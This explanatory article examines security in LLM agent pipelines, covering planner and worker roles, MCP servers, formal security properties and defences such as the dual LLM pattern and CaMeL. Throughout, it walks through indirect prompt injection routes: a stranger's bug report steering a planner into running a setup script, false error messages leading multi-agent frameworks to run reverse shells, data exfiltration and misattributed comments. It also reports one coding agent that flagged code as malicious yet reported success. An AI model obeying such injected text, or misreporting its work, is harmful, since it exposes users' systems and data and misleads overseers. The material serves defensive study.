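# Planner and worker roles, containers and the Model Context Protocol in LLM agent pipelines: what they secure and what they leave open

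## The parts of an agent pipeline and the security properties to test for

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes a text and computes a likely continuation one token at a time, where a token is a whole number that stands for a short piece of text. An agent pipeline is ordinary software that calls an LLM one or more times and carries out the actions the model's output selects, such as editing a file, querying a database or sending a message. Many pipelines connect their parts through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for offering tools and data to a model. How much harm a manipulated model can do depends mostly on which actions the surrounding software allows.

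### From text to action

A model's context window holds all the text the model can draw on at one moment. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares it to working memory and gives its size as up to a million tokens, depending on the model. The developer's instructions, earlier messages, tool definitions, results of past tool calls and the model's answer all count toward this limit.

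The program around the model runs a cycle called the agent loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes it for Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent that runs on the user's machine. The program assembles a prompt from the instructions, the list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer for the user, which ends the loop, or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the program executes it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

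A tool call has a fixed structure. Codex gives the model a definition of a tool named "shell", with a one-sentence description and a schema for its parameters, which include a command, a working directory and a time limit. To use the tool, the model emits its name and a set of arguments, such as the command that prints a project's README file. The program then runs the command and attaches the output under the call's identifier. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this as a contract in which the model emits a structured request and other code performs the operation. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that the application can also refuse the request. A developer can therefore place a check between request and execution that does not depend on the model's judgement.

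Each pass of the loop resends the accumulated history to the model, so a sentence from one tool result stays in the model's input at every later step until the program drops it or replaces it with a summary.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Developers can label the parts of a prompt. In OpenAI's interface, each message has a role, and Bolin lists the roles in descending order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant. The software then turns the labelled messages into a single sequence of tokens. The model has learned in training to give the labels weight, but its architecture does not enforce them. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) traces the problem to attention, the computation through which each token draws on the others, because it treats all tokens alike, whether they came from the developer or from a web page. The paper proposes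 wrapping instructions and data in tagged blocks and training the model to follow only the block that an explicit call names. That may well help, but it still relies on training to keep instructions and data separate.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) compares the internal states of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 300 texts that came from instructions and 300 that came from users. The statistical distance between the two groups is about 0.61 at the input, rises to about 0.91 at layer 8, and then falls steadily through layer 31, the last one measured. The paper concludes that the model partly separates the two kinds of text but loses the separation before the layers that determine its output. The measurement covers only one small model in a compressed form. The two sets of texts can also differ in style and subject, which would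 raise the distance even if the model didn't mark anything as an instruction.

The argument from design is stronger, and it rests on a comparison with databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for data, and the database runs it. Developers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data to the database separately, so that it never interprets the data as a command. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that LLMs have no equivalent way to separate the two, because internally "there is only ever 'next token'". He thinks developers may never mitigate prompt injection as fully as they did SQL injection. In his account, marking outside text as data makes attacks harder but still possible.

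Indirect prompt injection exploits this. An attacker with no access to the system hides instructions in data that the system will read, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. David C gives the example of a CV with hidden text that contains an instruction for a recruiter's screening tool to approve the candidate.

Some older security terms help describe what goes wrong once the model can also request tool calls. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parts that should not fully trust each other, such as where a stranger's email enters an assistant's context window. Least privilege means giving each part only the access its job needs, so an assistant that summarises mail can read the inbox but not send mail. A confused deputy is a program with legitimate privileges that is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. A mail assistant that can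 also send mail becomes one when it follows instructions in an incoming email to forward a private message.

Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose request it is serving. David C calls the LLM an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that one can only reduce the likelihood of confusion and the damage it does. He recommends a rule from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) reach a similar principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, which is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, the design must prevent that input from triggering any action with harmful side effects. Both rules sharply limit what an agent can do. An agent that reads a bug report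 from an anonymous account would, from then on, have about as much authority as that account, so it could not push a fix.

### A pipeline for fixing a bug

The maintainer of an open-source project, who keeps private repositories under the same account, might ask an agent to fix a bug reported in a public issue. One model call acts as the planner, which turns the request into steps and assigns them. Another acts as the worker, which reads the issue, looks up the error message on the web, edits the code, runs the tests and proposes the change. A role consists of the instructions, context and tools that the developer gives to a model call, and the same model can fill both roles.

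The worker reaches outside systems through two MCP servers, which are separate programs that offer tools. One works on the maintainer's public and private repositories, and the other searches the web. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the agent application the host, which runs clients that connect to the servers. The tests run in a container, a group of processes that has a restricted view of the machine but shares the operating-system kernel with the machine's other processes.

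| Input | Who can write it | Which part takes it in |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The maintainer | Planner |
| Standing instructions for each role | The agent's developer | Planner and worker |
| Tool names, descriptions and schemas | Whoever runs each MCP server | Planner and worker |
| The issue and its comments | Anyone with an account | Worker |
| Search results | The author of any page the search finds | Worker |
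| Source code and the packages it uses | Contributors and outside package authors | Worker and container |
| Test output | Whoever wrote the code that runs, the worker included | Worker |
| The worker's report on a step | The worker, and through it anyone whose text it has read | Planner |

The last row is easy to overlook. The planner never opens the issue, yet a stranger's words can reach it second-hand.

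Neither model call holds a credential. The agent application holds the key to the model provider's service, the search server holds the key to the search service, and the container holds nothing unless someone passes a secret into it. The repository server holds the valuable credential, an access token that opens every repository the maintainer has. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) explains that, with this arrangement, the service behind an MCP server generally receives only the server's identity, with no information about which agent made the request or why. The repository host therefore receives a valid token whether the maintainer's request or the stranger's issue prompted the call.

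The search server's key gives no access to the maintainer's data, but the server can still leak data because every query leaves the machine. Costa and colleagues therefore classify web search as a tool that returns public, untrusted data and may have effects that outsiders can observe.

### Six properties

Four of the properties worth testing for come from a formal model that Acharya and Gupta published in April 2026 in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*. The model treats a pipeline as a system that moves between states. A state records the open connections and the information and permissions each agent has, and each MCP operation, such as a tool call, leads to the next state. A trace is one complete run. Servers under a common policy form a trust domain, and every tool and data source has a security level between public and restricted. A property holds only if it holds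 on every possible trace.

Tool integrity is the simplest of them:

$$\forall \tau,\ \forall i:\quad \sigma_i \xrightarrow{\ call(t)\ } \sigma_{i+1} \;\Longrightarrow\; def_i(t) = def_{approved}(t)$$

Here $\tau$ is a trace, $\sigma_i$ is the state at step $i$, and $def_i(t)$ is the definition of tool $t$ at that step, which consists of its name, description and input schema. Whenever an agent calls a tool, the definition must equal the one the user approved. A program can check this by storing a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint of the text) at approval and comparing it with the current definition's hash before each call. If the repository server changes the description of its "read file" tool after the user approves it, the approval no longer counts.

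The formula does not detect hidden instructions that were already in a description when the user approved it. It also misses changes to a tool's code that leave the description the same, a limit that Acharya and Gupta acknowledge. Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, use the same name for a stricter requirement, that a tool do nothing at run time beyond its declared interface and documented behaviour. Their example of a violation is an image-generation add-on that also reads the user's SSH key, a login credential for remote machines, and sends it away. A hash comparison cannot detect this, so something has to confine the tool while it runs.

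Data confinement requires that information never pass from a higher security level to a lower one across trust domains unless someone has explicitly authorised the release. In the example, code from a private repository must not appear in a public comment or search query. Tracking the data is hard because the model rewrites what it reads, so a summary of a private file may share no sentence with the file. Acharya and Gupta list fine-grained tracking through an LLM among the open problems.

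Privilege boundedness limits an agent at any moment to the permissions that it has been granted and that the tools in use also declare. Acharya and Gupta hold that this also guards against chaining, where an attacker combines harmless tools for a harmful end. The formula does not seem to do so, because it pools the permissions of all the active tools. A worker allowed to read private files and post public comments can copy the files into the comments without exceeding its permissions. Acharya and Gupta's proposed architecture guards against chaining through separate rules about which tool may follow which.

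Context isolation means that what an agent learns from one server does not enter its calls to another unless a policy permits the transfer. This is broader than data confinement because it also covers public information. Pasting the stranger's error message into a web search reveals no secret but still breaks isolation. The worker has to run that search to fix the bug, so a usable pipeline needs a list of permitted flows, and the strength of the isolation depends largely on how narrow that list is.

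These definitions are more useful than the scores published with them. Acharya and Gupta sort attacks on MCP systems into 23 types and find that no existing defence covers more than 34% of them, against 91% for their own design. The 34% figure is for MCPSecBench, a benchmark that does not itself block attacks. They reached the 91% by matching the layers of their design to attack types on paper, and they state that nobody has implemented the design. Their model also assumes an opening handshake and a lasting session between client and server, but the protocol dropped both in its July revision, according to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The four properties still apply after that change because they concern calls and data flows and do not depend on a session.

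The remaining two properties come from other work. Control-flow integrity means that outside data cannot change which actions an agent takes or in what order. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate it with an assistant told to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Before it reads any data, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and then writing an email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a step or change the recipient, but it can still alter the body of the email.

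Bug fixing fits this property badly. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent when the planner has to see tool results to succeed, because different contents require different actions. Bug fixing is such a task, since the planner cannot know which file to edit before reading the report. Even with a fixed plan, a stranger could confidently misdescribe the bug, and the worker might then remove a safety check through calls that the plan allows. Qu and colleagues treat resistance to this as a separate property called judgment integrity, which requires that adding material that does not change the correct answer must not change the agent's decision. They find that systems that enforce rules on tool calls do not provide it, and none of the six properties here would either.

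Caller binding means checking each tool call against the identity of the party that made it. Huang and colleagues found that some MCP servers check nothing, while many check once, store the resulting access and let any later caller use it. A smaller number tie the access to the caller and require authorisation again for a new caller, and only these have caller binding. Of the 6,137 servers in the study, 46.4% had missing, cached or reused authorisation. For the repository server, the danger is that another program able to reach it could use the maintainer's token without possessing it.

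### What to ask of a boundary

A line between two boxes in a design diagram may represent a rule that software enforces or one that is only written in a prompt, and the diagram seldom shows which. For each line, it helps to check whether code enforces the rule, whether the model or anything the model reads can change it, and what it does not cover.

Suppose the worker's instructions forbid it to open private repositories. No code enforces that instruction, and the stranger's issue enters the same context window, where its text can contradict the instruction. The maintainer could instead give the repository server a token that grants access only to the public project. The repository host then enforces the restriction, and no text in the context window can expand the token's access.

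An attacker can still influence some code that runs outside the model. Costa and colleagues distinguish probabilistic defences, such as filters that try to recognise an injection, from deterministic ones, which apply a fixed rule. A filter runs as a separate program, but its verdict depends on text that the attacker writes. Qu and colleagues raise this objection to TaskShield, which uses an LLM to check whether each tool call serves the user's stated goal. They argue that an attacker can adapt to the checker as well. A file of access rules is exposed more directly if the worker is allowed to write to the folder that holds it.

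Coverage is the easiest of the three to get wrong, because a boundary can work perfectly and still enclose too little of the pipeline. Codex describes its sandbox in a message in the prompt, including which folders the agent may write to and whether it may use the network. According to Bolin, that sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool, while tools from MCP servers run outside it and must supply their own safeguards. If the bug-fixing pipeline were set up the same way, the project's tests would run inside the container, but the repository server, whose token covers every private repository, would run outside it.

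## Planner and worker roles in practice

The planner in the bug-fixing pipeline never opens the stranger's issue, and the worker may never see the maintainer's conversation. How much this separation protects depends on how the developer built the two roles, since a "worker" can be a paragraph of instructions or a separate service with its own account.

### What a role consists of

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user defines a worker, which Anthropic calls a subagent, in a single text file. The file's header gives the worker's name, a description of its purpose and, optionally, the tools it may use and the model it runs on. The text below the header becomes the worker's standing instructions. The model in the user's main conversation acts as the planner. It compares the task with the workers' descriptions, picks a worker and writes it a message explaining the job.

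Claude Code opens a fresh context window for the worker. It normally includes the worker's instructions, the planner's message, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the repository's state. It leaves out the user's conversation and the files the planner has already read. When the worker finishes, only its final report goes back to the planner, while the search results and test logs behind it stay in the worker's transcript. Workers run in the background by default, so the report usually arrives as a notification in a later turn.

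Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for web research. A lead agent makes a plan, saves it outside the context window in case the window overflows, and starts three to five subagents that search in parallel. When all have finished, it decides whether to start more. The developers found that each delegation message needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. In an early version, the lead agent told subagents only to research the semiconductor shortage. One looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips, while two others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains.

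Frameworks also differ in how they choose the next role. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) describes several options in AutoGen, an open-source framework whose default team has a file reader, a web browser, a coder and a code executor. A central orchestrator can pick the next role after each step, with or without a written ledger of the task's progress, or the software can call the roles in a fixed rotation. In each case, a role sees part of what the others have done.

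### What roles help with even without a hard boundary

On Anthropic's internal research test, Claude Opus 4 leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Claude Opus 4 working alone by 90.2%. Much of that gain probably comes from using more tokens. Multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as a chat, while single agents used about four times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic also warned that most coding tasks have less work that can run in parallel than research does, so a maintainer with one bug to fix should expect a smaller benefit.

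Separate contexts also have some security value. If a worker reads the issue instead of the planner, the stranger's text stays in the worker's context unless the worker repeats it in its report. A hijacked worker cannot leak the user's conversation unless it received that conversation or has a tool that can fetch it.

Claude Code stores each worker's transcript in its own file, so after an incident an investigator can see which worker read the issue and what it requested next. By default, these files are available for only 30 days before the program deletes them.

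A fork is a worker that starts with a copy of the whole conversation so far, along with the planner's instructions and tools, instead of a separate context. Forks suit tasks that would need too much background to explain, and the model can start one on its own because the feature is on by default. If a fork reads the stranger's issue, that text enters the same context window as everything the maintainer has discussed.

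### Three ways to separate the roles

The table compares three builds of the bug-fixing pipeline by what a worker could reach after the stranger's text has taken control of it.

| Build | What separates the roles | What a hijacked worker can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Roles as prompts in one process | Instructions to the model | Every tool the application offers, including those that open private repositories |
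| Tool lists enforced by the orchestrating code | A check in the program that carries out tool calls | The tools on its list, with the full reach of the credentials behind them |
| Separate services with their own credentials | Separate accounts, which the outside services check | Whatever its own account opens |

In all three builds, the worker can also reach the planner through its report.

A developer can separate the roles only in their prompts, giving each role its own instructions but leaving every tool available to all of them. Claude Code comes close to this when a worker's definition lists no tools, because the worker inherits most of the planner's tools, including all those from connected MCP servers. A worker told to review code without changing it still has access to the editing tools.

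Prompts are good enough for some limits. Early versions of Anthropic's research system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query, so Anthropic added guidelines to the prompts on how many subagents and tool calls to use. When the model ignores such a guideline, the result is usually a larger bill. Claude Code enforces its worker limit in code, so by default a request to start another worker fails when 20 are already running. A rule about private repositories also needs to be enforced in code, since one breach is enough to leak the private code.

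The header of a Claude Code worker can list allowed tools, forbidden tools, or both. The program removes any tool these lists rule out before the worker starts, so no text in the issue can restore it. A user can also attach a script that inspects each call before it runs. Anthropic's example is a database worker whose script allows only queries that read data.

One example in the documentation has a tool list that gives a worker the shell and three tools for reading and searching files, and it describes the worker as unable to edit or write files. The worker has no editing tools, but shell commands can also write files, so the description is accurate only if permission rules or a sandbox restrict the shell.

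Some mistakes remove the protection without a visible error. Claude Code ignores header fields it doesn't recognise and reports them only in a debug log, so a user who misspells the field for forbidden tools gets a worker that still has them. On macOS and Linux, a checking script that lacks permission to run fails without blocking anything. A developer can test such a rule by asking the worker to break it.

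The planner's settings can also override the worker's. In Claude Code, a permission mode determines which actions need approval, and a user can set a stricter mode for a worker. But if the main conversation runs in a mode that approves edits automatically or skips permission prompts, Claude Code ignores the worker's setting and runs the worker in that mode too. If the user grants a background worker's permission request for the rest of the session, the grant also covers the main conversation.

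Limiting which tools a worker can call doesn't limit what the credential behind those tools can access. A worker that refers to an MCP server already set up in the session shares the planner's connection to it. In the bug-fixing pipeline, a worker allowed to read issues through the repository server would use the same access token that gives access to the private repositories. The developer can split the job so that one worker reads the issue and searches the web while another edits the code. The first worker should get only a tool that reads issues in the public project, because a general file-reading tool would let it read private code and put it in a search query.

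The worker can instead run as its own service, with a token that grants access only to the public project, so a mistake in the planner's configuration doesn't widen the worker's access. A hijacked worker could still damage the public project and pass on anything it had legitimately read.

*Persona—Execution Separation* (Xi, 2026) describes a pilot platform for financial firms that similarly divides an agent between trust domains. One holds the persona, meaning the instructions and tone of the agent that staff talk to, and another carries out regulated work under audit. The persona domain starts a job by submitting a work order, which software checks against a fixed format. The second domain returns status summaries, while client records and figures are supposed to stay inside it. The bridge between the domains checks access rights, requests approval where the rules require it, scans outgoing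 content for sensitive data and records each crossing.

Xi aims to let staff reword the persona without having to validate the audited work again, and presents the design as a governance pattern rather than a security architecture. In the main test, on a small coding system built for the purpose, changing the persona left the sequence of execution steps unchanged in all 25 runs across five models. Xi calls this a check of the construction, since the code gave the persona's text no path to those steps.

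A test on an older build of the financial platform is more informative. The persona also had no influence on the audited work there, but only because nobody had connected the two. When Xi fed the persona's text into the process that produced that work, the work changed in both runs on each of two models. A developer who later connects them for convenience could remove the separation without noticing, and a written rule makes that less likely.

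An inspection before the redesign also found that the bridge let through more than its design allowed, because a search function returned whole documents to the conversational side. Xi kept the function as an exception and required the software to mask sensitive data in what it returns. Masking protects confidentiality, but an instruction hidden in a document can still get through. The paper's short threat analysis covers malicious messages sent from the conversation toward the audited work, whereas a planner has to deal with hostile text coming back from the side that does the work.

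The bridge's checks add little delay in this build. They took 41 to 69 milliseconds per job on the pilot platform, about 0.1% of the total time, excluding the wait for human approval. The larger burden is that operators have to maintain two sets of rules and keep one identity consistent across both.

It is hard to tell how common each build is. Xi compared eight open-source agent platforms, using their public documentation and code in August 2026, and found none that put persona and execution in separate trust domains. Xi made the comparison to show that the pattern is new, so it is weak evidence about pipelines in general. Companies may also build this separation privately on top of these platforms.

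### How a report carries an instruction upward

The stranger's text can reach the planner through ordinary steps:

1. The planner asks a worker to find the cause of the reported bug.
2. The worker requests the issue, and the agent application adds its text to the worker's context. The stranger has written that the error appears only after running an attached setup script.
3. The worker reports that reproducing the bug requires running the setup script.
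4. The application adds the report to the planner's context as the result of the delegation.
5. The planner takes the report as a finding and assigns the next step, which is to run the script.
6. A worker with shell access runs it.

This can happen without any model in the chain breaking a rule. The worker can summarise the issue accurately, and the planner can respond sensibly to the summary. But the summary omits the fact that a stranger made the claim, and the planner has no other record of it. Limiting each worker's tools doesn't help much, because the worker that read the issue may have no shell, but the planner can give the next step to a worker that does.

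Triedman and colleagues describe the worker as a confused deputy whose report makes the attacker's request look like output from a trusted part of the pipeline. They distinguish data, such as the contents of a file, from metadata, such as an error message or a progress report. The planner uses metadata to decide what to do next, so a false error message can redirect the pipeline even if the planner ignores instructions in the data.

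An injected instruction can spread between roles in other ways. A planner that has accepted one can pass it to its workers, because Claude Code workers treat messages from the agent that launched them as normal direction, within their own permissions. Workers with the messaging tool can also send it to each other. A user can give a worker persistent memory. Claude Code then enables the worker's tools for reading and writing files, and loads the first part of the memory file into the worker's instructions each time it starts. If a hijacked worker saved the injected instruction there, it would return as part of the worker's own instructions in a later session.

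### The first measurements

Triedman and colleagues tested this route in three open-source frameworks: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. They assumed that the user and all the roles were honest, and that the attacker controlled only a file or web page that the system would open. The page imitated an error message saying that the content could be accessed only by running a file. In most tests the file contained a reverse shell, a program that connects to the attacker's machine and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's. The researchers altered the code executor so that it wrote a marker and stopped instead of running the attack.

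The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, although only the OpenAI models worked with CrewAI. The researchers combined two wordings of the user's request with three styles of false error, and ran each combination ten times. In the main web test, the paper reports average success rates between 45% and 64%, depending on the framework and the method of choosing the next role. Some of these averages don't match the paper's detailed results. For AutoGen, a simple average of the published figures for the four models gives roughly 67% to 77%, but the paper reports 58% to 64%. Individual results ranged from 2% for MetaGPT with Gemini 1.5 Flash to 100% for AutoGen's fixed rotation with GPT-4o-mini.

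Even AutoGen's fixed rotation did not provide control-flow integrity, because the code executor got a turn in every round and the attacker's text could still influence what it did.

A model's own caution gave little protection. When the researchers asked directly for a reverse shell, GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never ran one. In the main web test, systems built on the same model got as far as running the attack in 58% to 90% of cases. The logs partly explain how this happened. In several CrewAI runs, the coding role recognised the program as malicious and wrote warnings into the code, but it reported success to the orchestrator, which then told it to run the code. In one AutoGen run, the coder refused, but the file reader wrote a reverse shell itself. The executor ran it despite the file reader's comment that it was dangerous and should not be run.

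The false error message is an instruction hidden in data, so it fits the ordinary definition of indirect prompt injection. The paper presents it as a new kind of attack because three older prompt-injection templates succeeded in at most 1% of runs, but that result seems too weak to support the claim. Those three templates worked badly on these systems, and a different wording might have done better.

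The models date from 2024, so the percentages do not estimate the risk with current ones. A newer model may well be less likely to follow an instruction in an error message to run a file. But with any model, the attack route through the worker's report exists wherever a planner chooses its next action from the worker's free text.

The researchers also tried to steal data from CrewAI, using a malicious page that told the system to compile a profile of the user and send it out. This worked in 3% to 65% of runs, depending on the models and on whether the attack came from a local file or the web. A container alone would not have prevented the theft, because the system needed that data for its work.

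### Labels, checks and narrower reports

*Unvalidated Trust* (Schwarz, 2025) calls it trust inheritance when a later stage accepts an earlier stage's output without checking it. The paper sorts 41 risk patterns by the mechanism behind them. Between 20 August and 10 September 2025, Schwarz sent text prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a DeepSeek model and the small open model Phi-3-mini. Schwarz recorded whether the models inferred a hidden intention and produced output that appeared to implement it.

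Most of the patterns rest on such observations. Schwarz never ran the output or connected it to a tool, so the harmful final step, in which software acts on what the model wrote, remains theoretical. The study is evidence about how models interpret ambiguous text. The experiments by Triedman and colleagues are much stronger evidence about what happens when other components act on the result.

Schwarz recommends that software record where each piece of text came from, treat transformed text as untrusted, and check again before the text affects a plan, a tool call or a stored memory. Schwarz had not yet tested the proposed defence based on these ideas. The main difficulty is the worker's summary, which mixes the stranger's claims with the worker's own conclusions. A cautious program could give the entire report the trust level of the least trusted text the worker had read. Under the rule David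 C recommends, the planner would then lose most of its privileges as soon as it read the first report.

Claude Code takes a milder approach. It adds a header to each worker's report stating that any instructions or claims of approval inside come from the worker and carry no authority from the user. It also scans the report and marks text that imitates Claude Code's own messages or mentions settings that turn off permission checks. The sentence about the setup script would pass this scan because it looks like a normal finding. Anthropic says that the scan does not judge whether content is malicious and does not replace limits on what a worker can access.

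The program more firmly enforces a related rule that no message from an agent can count as the user's approval of a pending request or change a worker's permission settings. A false report that the maintainer has approved the script may mislead the planner, but it won't count as an answer to the permission prompt. This protects the maintainer only if the permission mode causes a prompt to appear and the maintainer reads it before agreeing.

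Developers can also shorten the worker's report. Anthropic recommends that subagents save large results to files and return only a reference, mainly to save tokens and avoid errors in retelling. This also keeps a stranger's words out of the planner's context until the planner opens the file. Xi's status summaries are narrower and cover the state of a job, its steps and the people responsible. If software restricts those fields to fixed values, they leave almost no room for an instruction. CaMeL, a research design, goes further and derives the program's flow from the user's request alone. But a planner fixing a bug also needs to know which file is at fault, and the worker may be able to find that out only by reading the stranger's bug report.

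## Keeping untrusted data away from the planner

A planner that reads a worker's free-text report can act on an attacker's suggestion in it, even if the developer tightly limits the worker's tools. Some designs prevent this entirely. The planner either finishes its work before the pipeline opens the bug report, or refers to the bug report's contents by name without seeing them. An attacker then can't choose the agent's actions, but may still choose the data those actions use. Agents built this way also can't do some tasks that ordinary agents can.

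### Fixing the plan before reading outside data

In a plan-then-execute agent, a planner turns the user's request into a complete list of steps, and an executor carries them out in order. The executor can be a smaller model or plain code that maps each step to a function. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, contrast this with the ordinary agent loop, known as ReAct, where every tool result can influence the next choice. In a plan-then-execute agent, outside text can't add a step because the plan is fixed before that text arrives.

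This works only if software restricts the executor to the list. Some builds that Del Rosario and colleagues describe use a small ReAct agent as the executor for each step. If that agent can use every tool, a hostile web page can still redirect it mid-step. They therefore recommend giving the executor only the tools that the current step needs. For example, an agent that adds up a bill and then emails the total would have no access to email while doing the sum.

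*System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) proposes a stricter separation called f-secure. The planner may access only trusted information, a rule-based executor may access anything, and a security monitor enforces these limits. Anything derived from an untrusted source also counts as untrusted. In the bug-fixing pipeline, the planner would therefore receive neither the stranger's issue nor the worker's summary of it.

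### A reader without tools

A planner often needs something from untrusted text, such as an error message to search for. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, April 2023) proposed splitting the work between two models. The privileged model receives the user's request, plans the actions and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools.

An ordinary program called the orchestrator sits between the two models. It stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. When the privileged model requests a tool call that uses the variable, the orchestrator inserts the real value. The planner in the bug-fixing pipeline could have the reader extract the error message from the issue, then request a web search for it, without the stranger's words entering the planner's context window.

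Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include both designs in a set of six patterns that they published in June 2025.

| Pattern | How it limits outside data | What an injection in that data can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed set of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the model, which also can't react to results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes the list of tool calls before reading anything | Change the content passed to those calls |
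| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Give a wrong answer about its own document |
| Dual LLM | Only a model without tools reads the data | Change the values that model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a whole program before the data arrives | Change the values the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | Not its purpose, since it guards against injections in the prompt itself |

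The patterns make agents more secure by making them less general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they ask which narrower agents can offer them. They match the patterns to ten example applications, and list only the dual LLM pattern for a software engineering agent.

### When the plan holds and the data leaks

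Two years after proposing the dual LLM, Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, described a flaw that researchers at Google DeepMind had found in it. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are both in a file of meeting notes. Written as a program, the plan looks roughly like this:

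```
notes    = open_file("meeting notes")
title    = reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
address  = reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch(title)
send(document, to=address)
```

Suppose an attacker can add an instruction to the notes to return the attacker's address. The reader has no tools, but it can still return that address. The program then runs the same five steps in the same order and sends the document to the attacker. The attacker could also choose which document leaks by changing the title, which comes from the same file.

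Control-flow integrity holds throughout because no outside text added, removed or reordered a step. Data confinement fails at the last line, where the assistant sends a document to an address. The plan fixes that step in advance, but the attacker's text can still determine which document is sent and to which address.

The bug-fixing pipeline would have the same weakness if its plan were to read the issue, open the file named in it and quote the relevant lines in a public reply. The stranger could name a file in a private repository, and the fixed plan would not stop the pipeline from quoting it. A token restricted to the public project would prevent that particular leak.

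*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how well attacks of this general kind work. The attacks disguise the attacker's text as data that the agent trusts, such as the name of a comment's author. Because the text contains no instructions and the agent keeps working on the user's task, a defence that looks for foreign instructions has none to detect.

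With GPT-5.2, attacks using ordinary injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against the strongest agent defences, while attacks using false data succeeded up to 50% of the time.

One of their demonstrations resembles the bug-fixing pipeline. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI each attributed a stranger's comment on an issue to a maintainer and set out to run the command it contained. All three asked the user for approval first, but the explanation on the screen repeated the false attribution, so the user had little reason to refuse. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have acknowledged the reports.

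In the analysis by Choi and colleagues, neither plan-then-execute nor the dual LLM prevents these attacks. Software that tracks where each piece of data came from can prevent them if its rules are detailed enough.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL adds that tracking to the dual LLM. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), and Willison explains how it works:

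1. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It sees none of the data that the program will handle.
2. A custom interpreter runs the program. Where the program needs a fact from untrusted text, it calls the quarantined model, which has to return a value of a set type, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter attaches labels, called capabilities, to each value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. A value computed from untrusted data counts as untrusted too.
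4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels of the arguments against a policy for that tool. It can allow the call, refuse it or ask the user.

In the example with Bob, the address comes from the notes, so the interpreter labels it as untrusted. The policy for sending mail requires a trusted recipient. If the user hasn't already approved the address, the interpreter can stop and prompt them for approval. Checking the type alone wouldn't have helped, because the attacker's address is also a valid email address.

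The interpreter relies on where text came from, so it doesn't have to recognise an attack. Adaptive attackers, who revise their text until it works, have defeated many defences that try to detect injections, but rewording a sentence doesn't change which file it came from. The design can also keep the user's files from the company that hosts the planner. Extracting a fact is easier than planning, so a small model on the user's own machine can act as the reader.

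The CaMeL paper says the system "effectively solves" AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 user tasks with simulated tools whose results can contain injections. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, made the benchmark harder by adding an attacker that keeps rewriting its injection and learns only whether each version worked. They tested ten defences with five models. Some defences that constrain the agent's actions still protected it, but most of the ten either made the agent much less useful or left it insecure.

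One drawback of CaMeL's design is that the planner has to write code for tool results it hasn't seen. It therefore needs to know the structure of a result beforehand, while an ordinary agent can work it out by looking at the result. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to several agents that exchange messages. The standard tool descriptions in both of the paper's benchmarks left out this structure, and the researchers had to add it before either the original CaMeL or the extended version became reasonably useful. They call this a modest, one-time job. That seems fair for a fixed set of tools, but less so for an application whose users keep connecting new MCP servers written by other people.

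The policies are the larger burden because someone has to write and maintain them, and users who receive too many approval requests may start to approve them without reading them. The CaMeL paper names both problems and says that prompt injection is not fully solved.

A policy can also be both too strict and too permissive. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) examines CaMeL's rule for sending money in AgentDojo. Roughly, the recipient must come from the user's request and must be allowed to see the payment details. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks the payment because the email names the recipient.

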